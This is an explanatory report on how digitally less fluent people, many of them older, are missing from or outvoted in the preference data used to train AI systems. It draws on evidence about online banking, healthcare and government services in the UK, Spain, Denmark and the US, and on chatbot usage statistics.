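# Whose preferences count when AI reshapes services around digitally fluent users

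## Less fluent users and how AI systems learn what people want

Digital fluency is how easily a person can complete tasks through digital devices and services. It varies widely, and it has come to matter in everyday life as banks, health services and governments have moved online. Preference learning trains an AI system on people's choices or ratings so that it produces what they prefer. The system can learn only from recorded choices, and people with little digital fluency leave few records or misleading ones.

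*Digital Done Right* (2026), a report by the British older people's charity Age UK, describes Cynthia (not her real name), who is 90 and has never done anything online. Her nephew does her online banking. When she needs to see a doctor, she goes to the surgery in person, and the staff help her fill in the appointment forms. Suppose she also has to claim a benefit, and the benefits office wants the claim made online.

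Suppose also that the bank, the surgery and the benefits office each bring in an AI assistant and want it to suit their users. They could learn little about Cynthia from their records. The bank has a history of log-ins and payments on her account, but her nephew made them. The surgery has a form that a receptionist helped to complete. The benefits office would have a finished claim, but no record of how many people it took to finish it. If she is asked for a star rating at the end, somebody else will probably click on it. Cynthia can say clearly what she likes (she praises the surgery staff, and is glad to have family to help), but hardly any of that reaches the data.

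### A spectrum of fluency

Cynthia is at one end of a range of internet use. Age UK described the rest using 2023–24 interviews from wave 11 of the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, a survey carried out every two years with a nationally representative sample of thousands of people aged 50 and over in England. The charity sorted respondents aged 65 and over into four groups by how they used the internet.

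| Group | Share of people 65+ | Number in England | Bank online | Manage healthcare online | Use government services online, e.g. to claim benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally included | 15% | 1.6 million | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Partially included | 47% | 5.2 million | 82% | 56% | 14% |
| Partially excluded | 25% | 2.7 million | 31% | 23% | 7% |
| Excluded | 13% | 1.4 million | none | none | none |

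The digitally included go online daily or almost daily, at home and on the move. They nearly always use a smartphone and at least one other device, and they rarely or never need help. All of them bank and manage healthcare online. This uniformity suggests that the two activities helped to define the group, so it is better read as part of the definition than as a finding. The partially included are also online most days, but fewer than half use the internet away from home, and they do fewer things online.

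The partially excluded are the easiest group to misjudge because about 87% of them go online at least once a week, so a survey whose only question was "do you use the internet?" would count nearly all of them as users. Yet 66% have help some or all of the time, and their main online activities are email (62%), shopping (52%) and video or voice calls (48%). Among the excluded, who never go online, 49% say their IT skills are not good enough, 30% do not trust the internet with their data or fear fraud, and 24% have no reason to use it.

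Only a third of even the most fluent group had used a government service online in the previous three months, presumably because many had nothing to claim, so the low figures for less fluent groups in the table's last column do not all reflect inability. But Age UK also found that people with disabilities, in poor health or short of money are more likely to fall into the two excluded groups, so the groups that use government services online least probably have the greatest need for them. About one man in five is digitally included, compared with one woman in ten, though the gap between the sexes is small in the other three groups. These associations come from a single wave of a survey, so they cannot show whether poor health keeps people offline or whether both follow from something else, such as low income. The sample covers only England, though Age UK expects the rest of the UK to look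 similar.

From here on, "less fluent users" means people who use digital services rarely, for only a few tasks, with help or not at all, including those who need a service but cannot reach it online. The two excluded groups, about 4.1 million people, fit this definition, as do some of the partially included.

Age is an imperfect guide to digital fluency. Trevor, who is also in the charity's report, is 85 and tracks his household spending in Excel. Maureen, also 85, belongs to a specialist group on artificial intelligence and writes reports with ChatGPT. Elizabeth has a science degree and worked in clinical care, but she is taking a break from some of her volunteering because she cannot keep up with the technology. She is 64, too young to be included in the table above. Online banking does become less common with age, from 72% of people aged 65 to 74 to 31% of those aged 85 and over, but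 more than a quarter of the younger group do not bank online either.

Surveys of all adults differ on how old less fluent people are, largely because they define the group differently. The regulator Ofcom found that 6% of UK adults have no internet at home and that 83% of those without it are 65 or over, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have…* (2026). Good Things Foundation, a charity that campaigns for digital inclusion, uses a much broader definition in *Three-quarters of adults facing digital barriers are of working age* (October 2026). It counts anyone who faces at least one challenge in using digital technology, which includes 62% of UK adults, three-quarters of them under 65. The same research found that over 2.2 million adults depend on others to go online for them.

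Results from skills tests fall somewhere in between, and they too depend on the pass mark. In Ipsos' *Lloyds Essential Digital Skills 2025* (2025), based on 4,175 telephone interviews, 85% of UK adults could do all eight of the most basic tasks, such as opening a browser or connecting to Wi-Fi, without help. On a broader measure of skills for everyday life, 92% passed. But passing requires only one task in each of five areas, and only 53% can do every task, as Digital Unite's *digital inequality facts stats* (2026) points out. The same digest of the Lloyds data reports that, of the people who have some but not all of the basic skills, 10% are aged 18 to 34 and 23% have a degree. It also reports that 10% of 18- to 24-year-olds dropped a skill band in a year, against 5% of over-70s, though this comparison slightly favours the older group because anyone already in the bottom band cannot drop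 further.

Age is a poor stand-in for digital fluency when companies choose people to help train AI. A company could recruit the right proportion of over-65s to rate its chatbot but still end up with only digitally fluent people, because it found them all through a website.

### Compare, combine, fit, train

The main form of preference learning for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps, which an invented example can illustrate. Someone asks a clinic's AI assistant how to change an appointment. Answer *a* explains how to do it in the clinic's app. Answer *b* gives a phone number and the hours when someone will pick up.

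First, annotators, the people whom the developer pays or recruits to judge outputs, compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. Second, if several annotators have judged the same pair, the developer combines their verdicts. A majority vote gives the same label whether the split was six to four or ten to nothing, but keeping the percentages preserves the difference. If each pair has only one judge, the verdicts are combined in the third step instead, without anyone having chosen a rule for it. In that step, the developer fits a reward model, a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that annotators would be likely to choose. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to train the language model, making high-scoring answers more probable.

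The usual way to turn choices into scores is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here *a* and *b* are two answers to the same question, and r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores for them, which can be positive or negative. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. P is the predicted probability that an annotator who sees both answers will pick *a*. If the app answer scores 2 and the phone answer scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Equal scores give 0.5. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the choices in the dataset most probable, so if 73% of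 annotators picked the app answer, the fitted gap will be close to 1.

Two situations could produce that 73%. Every annotator might lean mildly towards the app and pick it about three times in four, or 73 people in 100 might always want the app while the other 27 always want the phone number, because an app is no use to them. The formula has one score per answer and doesn't include who is judging, so the gap is the same in both situations, and the fourth step pushes the assistant towards the app in both. The score does depend on the question, so the system can take account of a user writing "I don't have a smartphone", but most people asking about an appointment don't mention how comfortable they are with technology.

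Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of "post-training", the process developers use to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Post-training also includes training on examples of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a computer can check. Preference training mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to write down. So whether an assistant gets a benefit rate right depends largely on other methods. Preference training has much more influence on how long the explanation is, whether it assumes the user has an app, and whether it mentions a phone line, which are also the things a less fluent user would notice first.

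Coyne distinguishes three things an annotator's choice might stand for. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for; they may supply evidence about some fact, including what the public thinks; or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the people the system will affect. OpenAI openly took the first approach with InstructGPT, an influential early use of RLHF on language models. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened candidate annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Anthropic, in work from the same year, did not filter its annotators by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

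Whether Cynthia's absence counts as a fault depends on which role the annotators play. If they merely extend the designers' taste, a pool without anyone like her is working as intended. If they are evidence of what the public wants, the pool is a bad sample. If they hold authority as representatives, the developer has nobody who could speak for her.

### Four ways to be underrepresented

The problem takes several forms, and a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. People often describe only one of them, missing data.

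Cynthia is absent from the data because she makes no comparisons and leaves no ratings of her own, so no method of fitting the data will recover what she wants. Statisticians would call this selection bias, error that arises because the people in the data differ from the people whom the data should describe. Centre for Ageing Better's *A cycle of invisibility* (2026) argues that ageism leads to gaps in data about older people, and that governments and businesses then make decisions without knowing what older people need or prefer. The Centre is a campaigning charity and its argument concerns data of all kinds, but the mechanism applies readily to AI training.

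A person can also be present in the data but misread. Two annotators choose the answer with the phone number, one because it is shorter and the other because she cannot use the app. The dataset records two identical choices. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) stresses that a comparison contains neither the reason for a preference nor its strength. Comparisons also give annotators no way to separate what they want for themselves from what they think would be good for everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that when several answers to a question are acceptable, it is unclear what a pooled label measures. Cynthia is an everyday example of someone who is misread, since her bank account makes her look like a confident user of online banking.

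Experiments support treating misreading as a separate problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites work by Fleisig and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues in which models predicted the majority's choices well but systematically mispredicted those of minority annotators. The annotators disagreed because their preferences differed, not because they labelled carelessly.

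Some people are outvoted even though the system reads their preferences correctly. The 27 annotators who always want the phone number may be perfectly consistent, and the developer may know exactly what they want, but they lose when one reward model serves everybody. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes the unfairness to the training objective itself, which gives a preference influence in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The paper adds that when a reward model guides an AI agent through many steps, the same minority can lose at each of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already proved that when annotators differ in ways the data do not record, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives across all voters. Digital fluency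 is usually one of these unrecorded differences.

Misreading and outvoting can be hard to tell apart from outside, since the assistant recommends the app in both cases. One test is whether the system can predict what less fluent users would choose. If it can't, it has misread them, and better questions might help. If it can but still recommends the app to them, they have been outvoted, and better questions won't change the recommendation. Recruitment alone won't change it either. If a developer adds an absent group to the data in proportion to its share of the population, a small group that wants something different will still be outvoted. How often less fluent users do want something different is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

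The last kind arises after training, when a service is in use and its owners judge it only by the people it serves, leaving those it fails *uncounted*. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) shows how this develops when a model is trained to keep average error low. Groups for whom the model works badly are more likely to stop using it, so they make up a smaller share of the next round's data, and their errors count for even less in training the next model. A model that starts out fair can therefore become unfair without anybody changing the objective. In an example from *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), two groups begin at nearly equal size, but one shrinks over time, possibly to a small fraction of active users, because people who receive no recommendations leave.

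Testing may not catch this, because users can give feedback only on what a system has shown them. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes between feedback in the training data, which can amplify bias in who and what the data represent, and feedback in the test data, which can bias the evaluation. The average score may even rise as dissatisfied users drop out.

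These models assume people are free to leave a platform, so they fit a video site better than a benefits office. Someone who gives up on an online claim form still needs the money. She may phone, ask a relative, or go without, and each leaves a different record or none. David, 73, who has no email address, rang his GP's surgery and listened to a long recorded message about using a computer for triage. The first person he spoke to was basically unwilling to give him an appointment, and he told her he might have to register somewhere else. A colleague rang back half an hour later and sorted it out. A satisfaction survey of patients who had completed the online form would not have included him, whether he stayed with the surgery or left.

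## What happened when banks, health services and governments moved online

David's surgery expected patients to use a computer before they spoke to anyone. People who own a computer can still fail at a later step. An online task usually requires a device, an account and proof of identity. The user then has to find the right page and sometimes recover from an error. Someone who fails at any of these steps needs an offline route (by phone, by post or face to face), which the organisation may have withdrawn.

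Small losses at each step can add up to a large loss by the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 in 100 people can manage each of the five online steps, and that failing one step doesn't make a person more likely to fail another. Then about 77 in 100 (0.95⁵) would finish the task. In practice the same people tend to fail at several steps, so the true loss is probably smaller. If the same five people failed every step, 95 would finish. A manager who knows only that 95% of people can do each step therefore can't tell how many finish the task.

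### Where people drop out

A third of older people in the UK do not use a smartphone and 12% do not use any mobile phone, according to Age UK figures in Rural Services Network's *Digital Shift Could Deepen Inequality* (2025). The network adds that many rural areas lack reliable broadband or mobile signal, which stops even people who want to go online. Among older people in England who never go online, Age UK found that about four times as many blame their own lack of skills as blame poor broadband (13%), poor equipment (12%) or the expense (11%).

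A patient who sees a GP and two hospitals may have to open several accounts, each with a password to remember, because different parts of the health service use different apps and websites. Age UK describes this problem at length but does not count the people who give up at this stage.

The British government built an online identity system called Verify and used it for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, reported in *Investigation into Verify* (2019) that only 38% of claimants managed to prove their identity online with it. The others had to do it another way, often at a jobcentre, so failing the online check meant extra time and travel but not necessarily losing the benefit.

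Navigation is hardest for people with poor sight or memory. *Exploring Digital Ageism*, a literature review from the Older People's Commissioner for Wales, lists complicated menus, small type and weak contrast as common faults. These persist partly because developers often test designs on people under 45, and tend to pick digitally able people when they do recruit older testers. The review also warns against the opposite mistake of designing for a frail and slow old person, because many older users find the resulting products patronising. It gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence that these faults exist than of how many people they stop.

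When something goes wrong, a fluent user tries again or searches for the answer. Elizabeth, the former clinician, arrived for physiotherapy and could not get her online appointment to show on her phone. She says that when she phones an organisation for help, she is either sent back to the website or left on hold. The problem extends beyond older people. HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, in which 26% of consumers found it difficult or impossible to reach the right person about a query by any channel.

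People who seek help offline may still be directed to the internet. One person told Age UK they had phoned for a Blue Badge, the parking permit for disabled people. Staff said to use the website, the caller said "I can't do that", and there was no other number to try. Arvind, 79, says that when he tells officials he has no computer, they ask whether a grandchild or a neighbour could help.

These people suffered different harms. The Blue Badge caller lost access, at least for a time. Elizabeth faced a delay. Another of Age UK's interviewees could not find a cheaper train online and would have paid ten pounds too much for her ticket if a clerk had not pointed it out. Cynthia can bank only through her nephew, so she depends on a helper, meaning someone who uses a digital service with or for her. Andrew, 82, banks online without trouble but simply dislikes parking apps and would drive past any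 car park that required one. Any of them could give a survey answer such as "I prefer to do it in person", and most of the figures that follow mix at least two of these harms.

### Branches and banking hubs in the UK

Banks say they close branches because customers have stopped coming. Santander's customers now make 96% of their transactions digitally, and branch transactions have fallen by 66% since 2019, according to MoneyWeek's *Santander to close 44 branches across the UK*. But these figures count transactions rather than customers, so the share of customers who need a branch could be well above 4%. Someone who moves money on an app every day makes hundreds of transactions for every few that a less fluent customer makes at the counter.

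The consumer organisation Which? (2026) has counted 6,872 branch closures since January 2015, or 69% of the network. The pace has slowed from a peak of 867 in 2017, but banks had already scheduled 315 for 2026 when Which? did its count in the summer. Nearly six million people live in parliamentary constituencies with no branch left.

Access fell less than the closures suggest, because many of the closed branches were near others. According to HM Treasury, 79.6% of the population lived within three miles of a branch of a larger bank or building society in 2025, down from 87% in 2022. That is a much smaller drop than the 69% fall in branches, though three miles is a long way for someone who has stopped driving. In the FCA's survey, 17% of adults found it difficult to get to a bank by their usual transport.

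Shared banking hubs are meant to fill the gaps left by branch closures. The big banks pay for them through a non-profit company, Cash Access UK, and about 240 were open by mid-2026. Customers of any major bank can pay in or withdraw cash, check a balance or pay a bill at the counter on any weekday. For anything more complicated, such as a power of attorney, they need someone from their own bank, who may come one day a week or not at all. At Cash Access UK's *Didcot banking hub*, HSBC is due to send someone on Wednesdays, and Lloyds will send someone on Mondays once it has closed its local branch.

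Cash Access UK reports that hubs met 95% of their customers' cash and banking needs, a figure that Which? (2026) quoted in its evidence to a government review. The figure probably overstates how well hubs serve local people, because those whose bank sends nobody to the local hub have little reason to go there and so are unlikely to be among the customers who answered.

That review, the Independent Review's *Access to Banking Services*, came out in November 2026. Its chair, Richard Lloyd, concluded that more than three million adults regularly rely on in-person banking, or more than four million including occasional users. Which? reports a similar number of current account holders who do not bank online or by app, 3.3 million, but the two groups may differ. Some people who never bank online manage by phone or through a helper, and some confident app users need a branch after a death in the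 family. Both groups are far smaller than the number of people who would like a branch. In Age UK's 2022 research, 75% of older people wanted to do at least one banking task in person, but only 27% mainly used a branch or other physical location.

The review also gives a rough idea of how many people lose access altogether. Some estimates it received suggest that about 40% of consumers have been unable to reach a local in-person service after cutbacks, and that nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed. Together, these figures imply that a little under 8% of all consumers could not do that banking. The other 32% or so presumably travelled further, went online or got help, so they faced delay, cost or dependence rather than exclusion. The review calls unmet need difficult to quantify, partly because help from friends and relatives hides it. Nearly one in five UK adults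 helps somebody else with online banking, according to research that Age UK cites. This help can be risky, since an older person may have to trust someone they hardly know with a password.

Lloyd judged the harm "material and recurring", and said it included financial losses, stress, risk-taking and lost time. But he pointed out that bank customers ultimately pay for branches, even if they never visit one, and that better apps and phone lines could reduce the need for them. The government has promised a law to protect in-person banking.

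Most people have gained from the move to online banking. Three-quarters of day-to-day account holders used a banking app in the year to 2024, and account holders report high satisfaction with apps, branches and banking hubs. For some people who struggle to get to a branch, an app is more accessible.

### What a petition changed in Spain

Carlos San Juan, a retired urologist from Valencia, could not work his bank's cash machine. The staff would not come out to help and would not let him in without an appointment. He wrote a manifesto called "I'm elderly, not an idiot", which about 100 friends and acquaintances signed in December 2021. It collected nearly 650,000 signatures online, the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

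The banks responded quickly. On 21 February 2022 their three trade associations agreed ten measures for customers over 65 and people with disabilities, to take effect within six months, as set out in AEB's *Banks strengthen personalised service for older people with new measures* (2022). Branches would extend teller services to run from at least 9 a.m. to 2 p.m., though banks could provide these "at the counter or at an ATM". Older customers would get priority at busy times. Banks would also train staff, offer a free priority phone service, simplify their apps and repair broken cash machines within two working days.

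A year later, according to El Cronista, the associations reported that 81% of branches had extended their hours, double the number of a year earlier, and that banks had trained 70,000 employees and answered 2.4 million calls.

Coverage also improved, even though the network kept shrinking. *Edadismo en el sistema bancario*, by Fabiola Meco Tébar, a legal scholar at the University of Valencia, reviews the official monitoring reports. Banks closed another 1,367 branches and 778 cash machines in 2022. Yet the number of municipalities of more than 500 people with no in-person access point fell from 243 at the end of 2021 to 85 in September 2023, and the population living in them fell by 65%, from 211,550 to 74,680. Post offices, mobile branches and banking agents filled many of the gaps. By July 2026, 99.4% of people had an in-person access point in their own municipality, according to CECA (2026),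 one of the three trade associations. The central bank, which has less reason to present the industry favourably, also found that in-person access had improved, especially for older and rural people, and announced the finding with its annual inclusion report (Banco de España, 2026).

These coverage figures have little to do with San Juan's complaint. A cash machine can count as an access point, so by this measure he had access to banking even while he stood in front of a machine he could not use. He lived in a large city with plenty of branches, so he would have counted as having access both before and after the protocol.

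The agreement provided for surveys of users, which would have settled the matter, but Meco Tébar found none in the monitoring reports. She also points out that the protocol is voluntary, sets no penalties, and gives customers no way to enforce it. Later surveys help only a little. More than 80% of Spaniards report no particular difficulty in getting banking services, according to AEB's *The banking sector confirms progress in financial inclusion* (2025), but that figure is an average for all ages, and almost one person in five could still have difficulty. Cash remains the main means of payment for 79% of people over 64, a higher share than in 2023, according to Banco de España's *Informe de Inclusión Financiera 2025*. Spain's statistics office, INE, is now planning its own financial inclusion survey because existing statistics cover the subject only in part.

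So the protocol probably lengthened opening hours and helped bring services back to small towns. We don't know whether older customers can now do their banking more easily. In July 2026, older people were again demanding in-person service from the banks, according to *Los mayores exigen de nuevo a la banca que garantice atención presencial* (Pintor Sánchez-Ocaña, 2026).

### Seeing a doctor

Trevor, the 85-year-old with the household spreadsheet, uses an app to order repeat prescriptions and ask for appointments, which he says makes life a lot easier. England's health service wants more patients to do the same. According to the Centre for Ageing Better, the government's ten-year plan makes the NHS App the central way into health services. Since October 2025, the national GP contract has also required practices to keep their online request forms open throughout the working day. A patient with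 a non-urgent problem can fill in a form at lunchtime instead of joining a telephone queue at eight in the morning. If enough people do that, the queue should shorten for those who still phone.

By contrast, their surgery told Garth, 79, and his wife that it was no longer allowed to make appointments by telephone. The contract contains no such ban, so somebody had misunderstood it, but a patient on the phone is in no position to argue. Age UK found that practices differ widely in how they treat patients who are not confident online, sometimes within the same area. It also cites the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England and has linked digital exclusion and poorly suited digital tools to missed appointments and delays in care.

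In England, 47% of over-65s had managed some of their healthcare online in the previous three months. Better measurements of who drops out come from the United States, where many appointments moved to video during the pandemic. Lauren Eberly and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Characteristics Associated With Telemedicine Access…*, followed 148,402 patients of one large health system who were scheduled for telemedicine appointments in the spring of 2020. About 54% completed one. After adjusting for other characteristics, the study found that patients aged 75 or over had 0.67 times the odds of completing a visit that patients under 55 had. For example, if 60 in 100 of the younger patients completed theirs (odds of 1.5), about 50 in 100 of the oldest group would have done so (odds of about 1). Among patients who completed a visit, the oldest group had about half the younger group's odds of having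 it by video rather than by phone.

The study cannot show why people missed their appointments, and some may have got care later in another way. Kenneth Lam and colleagues (2020) looked at likely causes in *Assessing Telemedicine Unreadiness Among Older Adults in the United States During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They used a 2018 national survey of 4,525 people aged 65 or over and counted a person as unready for a video visit if, for example, they had no suitable device, had not recently used the internet, could not see or hear well enough, or probably had dementia. By this test, 38% of older Americans were unready, as were 72% of those aged 85 or over. The main reason was inexperience with technology. Even if everyone with someone to help could get the call set up, 32% would still be unready.

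Lam and colleagues inferred readiness from survey answers without watching anyone try to make a call, so some of the people they counted as unready would surely have coped. Their telephone figures are still useful because a phone call is the usual offline alternative. They estimated that 20% of older people were unready even for a telephone visit, because of poor hearing, difficulty in communicating or dementia. A surgery that replaces its front desk with a choice of app or phone line leaves these patients without a workable offline route.

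### Government letters and benefits

Denmark has gone further than Britain or Spain by requiring residents aged 15 or over, since November 2014, to receive official letters in an online mailbox called Digital Post. A letter counts as delivered once it is in the mailbox, even if nobody opens it, so people who cannot log in may miss a deadline they didn't know about.

People can apply to their municipality for an exemption and get their letters on paper. The grounds include a disability that prevents them from using the system, having no computer with internet access at home, language difficulties, and practical trouble getting a digital ID. In 2025 about 270,000 people were exempt, roughly one in twenty of the people the rule would otherwise cover. That number is a poor measure of how many people have difficulty, because it leaves out those who rely on a relative to read their Digital Post.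 But the scheme gives Danish authorities a list of people who cannot use the digital service, which is unusual and useful. A British council, for example, may know nothing about a caller who hung up.

The Danish exemptions and the British surveys don't show what happens to people who have no offline route. Two American studies come closer, because each compared places that had lost help with places that hadn't yet lost it. Most of the people in these studies were not old.

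In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied closures of local Social Security Administration offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. Most adult applicants are of working age. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas whose office closed later, which makes other differences between the areas a less likely explanation for the result. Around closed offices, disability applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, and the decline lasted.

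The number of recipients fell by a larger percentage than the number of applications, which would not have happened if the closures had only put off people with weak claims. If 50 of every 100 applications would have succeeded, for illustration, a closure would leave 90 applications and 42 awards, a loss of 10 applications and 8 awards. Either most of the people who gave up would have qualified, or some who still applied had less help and lost claims they would otherwise have won. The largest falls were among people with little education and moderately severe conditions.

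Deshpande and Li found that when offices closed, crowding at the neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey. Their study looks at closures rather than moves online, and it does not measure digital fluency. But the same could happen wherever an organisation moves most of its work online and cuts its staff to match, because people who still need help in person would have to queue for fewer staff.

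In the 2000s, Indiana hired IBM to process welfare applications remotely, replacing local caseworkers with call centres, online forms and a central office for documents. The system reached about two-thirds of the state's counties before the state abandoned it. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer (2023) used linked records on nearly three million recipients to compare counties that had switched with those that had not. A year after the switch, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, by 24% in cash assistance for families with children and by 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

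Wu and Meyer attribute much of the difference between the programmes to recertification, the periodic check that people already on a benefit still qualify. Needier people dropped out at this stage, while the new applicants who failed to get in were on the whole less needy. An average over both groups would have hidden this difference. The fall in Medicaid enrolment largely persisted after the state scrapped the system, so repairing a service does not necessarily bring back the people it lost.

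The Indiana system had its own faults, and a well-run online service would surely lose fewer people. Enrolment records also cannot show how many of the people missing from them managed without the money. But both studies measure loss of access directly, unlike the banking surveys, and in both, many of the people who lost access were those the programme was meant to serve.

### Will the problem pass as today's fluent adults grow old?

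Many people now in their fifties have used computers at work for decades. One argument is that by 85 they will routinely bank and see the doctor online, and offline services will disappear for lack of users. Age UK's figures for England seem at first to support this.

| Age | Bank online | Manage healthcare online | Look up government services online | Use government services online, e.g. to claim benefits |
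|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 72% | 55% | 53% | 18% |
| 75–84 | 51% | 41% | 34% | 9% |
| 85+ | 31% | 24% | 22% | 6% |

The reasons people give for staying offline, too, suggest that much of today's exclusion will probably pass. The most common is lack of skill, which a lifetime of practice should fix. Only 8% mention their eyesight and 5% their health. Inexperience was also the main cause of unreadiness in Lam and colleagues' study.

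But a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the effect of being born earlier from the effect of being older. The people over 85 in the table may bank online less because they never learned, or because they learned and then stopped. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to tell which. There is some evidence of stopping. According to the Rural Services Network's report of Age UK's figures, 7% of older people in the UK, about 920,000, cut down their internet use in a single year. The report does not give the number who increased theirs, so this does not prove a net decline, but it does show that people who are online at 70 may not still be online at 80.

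Using an online service generally requires remembering passwords and having hands steady enough for a keyboard or touchscreen, and old age often makes both harder. The 20% in Lam and colleagues' study who were unready even for a phone call were limited by hearing problems, speech problems or dementia, which people who grew up with computers can also develop. Some people with such difficulties may describe them to an interviewer as poor IT skills, in which case the 8% and 5% are too low.

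Technology also keeps changing. Fourteen years ago, at 64, Elizabeth managed well with her charity's systems, when "the internet stuff was pretty simple". She couldn't work the later systems, and the charity had no time to show her how. The Centre for Ageing Better points out that employers often train their staff in new software, but this training stops at retirement. Someone who retires fluent in 2026 could find the services of 2046 as strange as Elizabeth finds today's.

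Of people aged 65 to 74, 28% do not bank online. If everyone in this group kept their present habits until 85, more than a quarter would still need another way to bank, even if nobody lost any skills. The real share might be lower, because some will learn and those who live longest tend to be healthier and better off, but it is unlikely to be near zero.

The objection also assumes that only older people have this problem. In 2025 only 60.4% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had at least basic digital skills, according to Eurostat figures in Skai.gr's *Όταν όλα γίνονται μέσω app* (2026). About one in three people aged 65 to 74 had them, but that age group is too small to account for most of the people without basic skills. The families who lost cash assistance in Indiana and the Universal Credit claimants who could not get through Verify already belong to the more fluent generation,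 so generational change will not solve their problem.

The Independent Review expects a significant minority to need in-person banking for the foreseeable future, and nothing in the evidence from health and government services suggests that they will be different. That minority will probably shrink, and those who remain are likely to be sicker, poorer and more isolated than less digitally fluent users are today. A smaller group costs more per person to serve offline, and there will be even fewer records from which an AI system could learn what these people want.

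## Who supplies the data on preferences

Developers collect data on people's preferences from annotators, who may be paid or volunteers, and from ordinary users. Users supply it without setting out to, when they type into a chatbot or click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under its answers.

AI also affects people who belong to neither group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose doctor uses a language model to help with clinical notes. Cynthia would be in much the same position if the receptionist at her surgery used one to fill in her appointment form.

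### Who uses chatbots

Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports figures for the United States from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults.

| | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | All adults | Representation ratio, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use an AI chatbot | 66% | 23% | 49% | 0.47 |
| Ever use ChatGPT | 61% | 19% | 44% | 0.43 |
| Use a chatbot daily | 31% | 7% | 24% | 0.29 |
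| Use a chatbot several times a day | 21% | 4% | 16% | 0.25 |

A representation ratio is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the relevant population, so 1 means proportional. Here the "data" are the people who use chatbots. Suppose 20 in every 100 adults were 65 or over. Then 23% of them, or 4.6 people, would use chatbots, out of 49 users in all. Their share of users would be 9.4%, which divided by their 20% share of adults gives a ratio of 0.47. The 20 cancels out, so dividing 23 by 49 gives the same answer however many older people there are.

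Older Americans are about half as common among chatbot users as in the population, and only about a quarter as common among people who use a chatbot several times a day. These frequent users presumably produce most of the records.

The gap is closing, at least for occasional use. Pew found that only 12% of Americans aged 65 or over had used a chatbot in 2024, though it worded the question slightly differently then. AARP, an American organisation for older people, found that use among over-50s rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, according to The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026). Many of these newer users are still unsure of themselves. Based on Pew's figures, about one in four chatbot users aged 65 or over feels very or extremely confident using them, compared with nearly half of those under 30.

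Pew also found that 38% of people aged 65 or over read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 23% use chatbots. So some older people read what AI produces without typing anything into a chatbot.

### Whose messages ChatGPT receives

OpenAI publishes statistics, called Signals, on a sample of a million ChatGPT messages a month. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reviews the files the company released in October. People aged 65 or over sent 2.7% of messages in September 2026, up from 0.9% in July 2024. Adults aged 18 to 24 sent 30.6%, about eleven times as many. A table by the marketing firm Thrive Agency (2026), based on an earlier release, puts the older group's share at 2.4% for March.

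Roughly one adult in seven worldwide is 65 or over, or about 14%. The representation ratio is therefore:

2.7 / 14 ≈ 0.19

Older people send about a fifth of the messages they would send if every adult sent the same number. The figure used for their share of the adult population is approximate and should exclude countries where OpenAI does not operate, but this makes little difference. Any share between 12% and 17% gives a ratio of actual to expected messages between 0.16 and 0.23.

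Other caveats matter more. Signals counts messages rather than people, so one retired enthusiast can outweigh dozens of people who ask a question once a month. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only plans that individuals manage, and its age figures include only users who told the company their age. If older users are less willing to give their age, their true share is higher than reported. The sample also leaves out people who deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data. Excluding those who refused helps show who supplies training data.

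If Cynthia's nephew asked ChatGPT about her pension, the message would be counted under his age. The over-65s who send messages can all use a chatbot or have someone beside them who can. The ratio for less fluent users is probably well below 0.19, and for people who never go online it is close to zero. Nobody can calculate it from these files, because OpenAI does not record how fluent its users are.

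A developer who looked only at messages about everyday life would still find few from older people. In Thrive Agency's table, people aged 65 or over sent 2.3% of requests for practical guidance and 2.8% of requests for information. Their share was lowest for technical help, at 1.8%.

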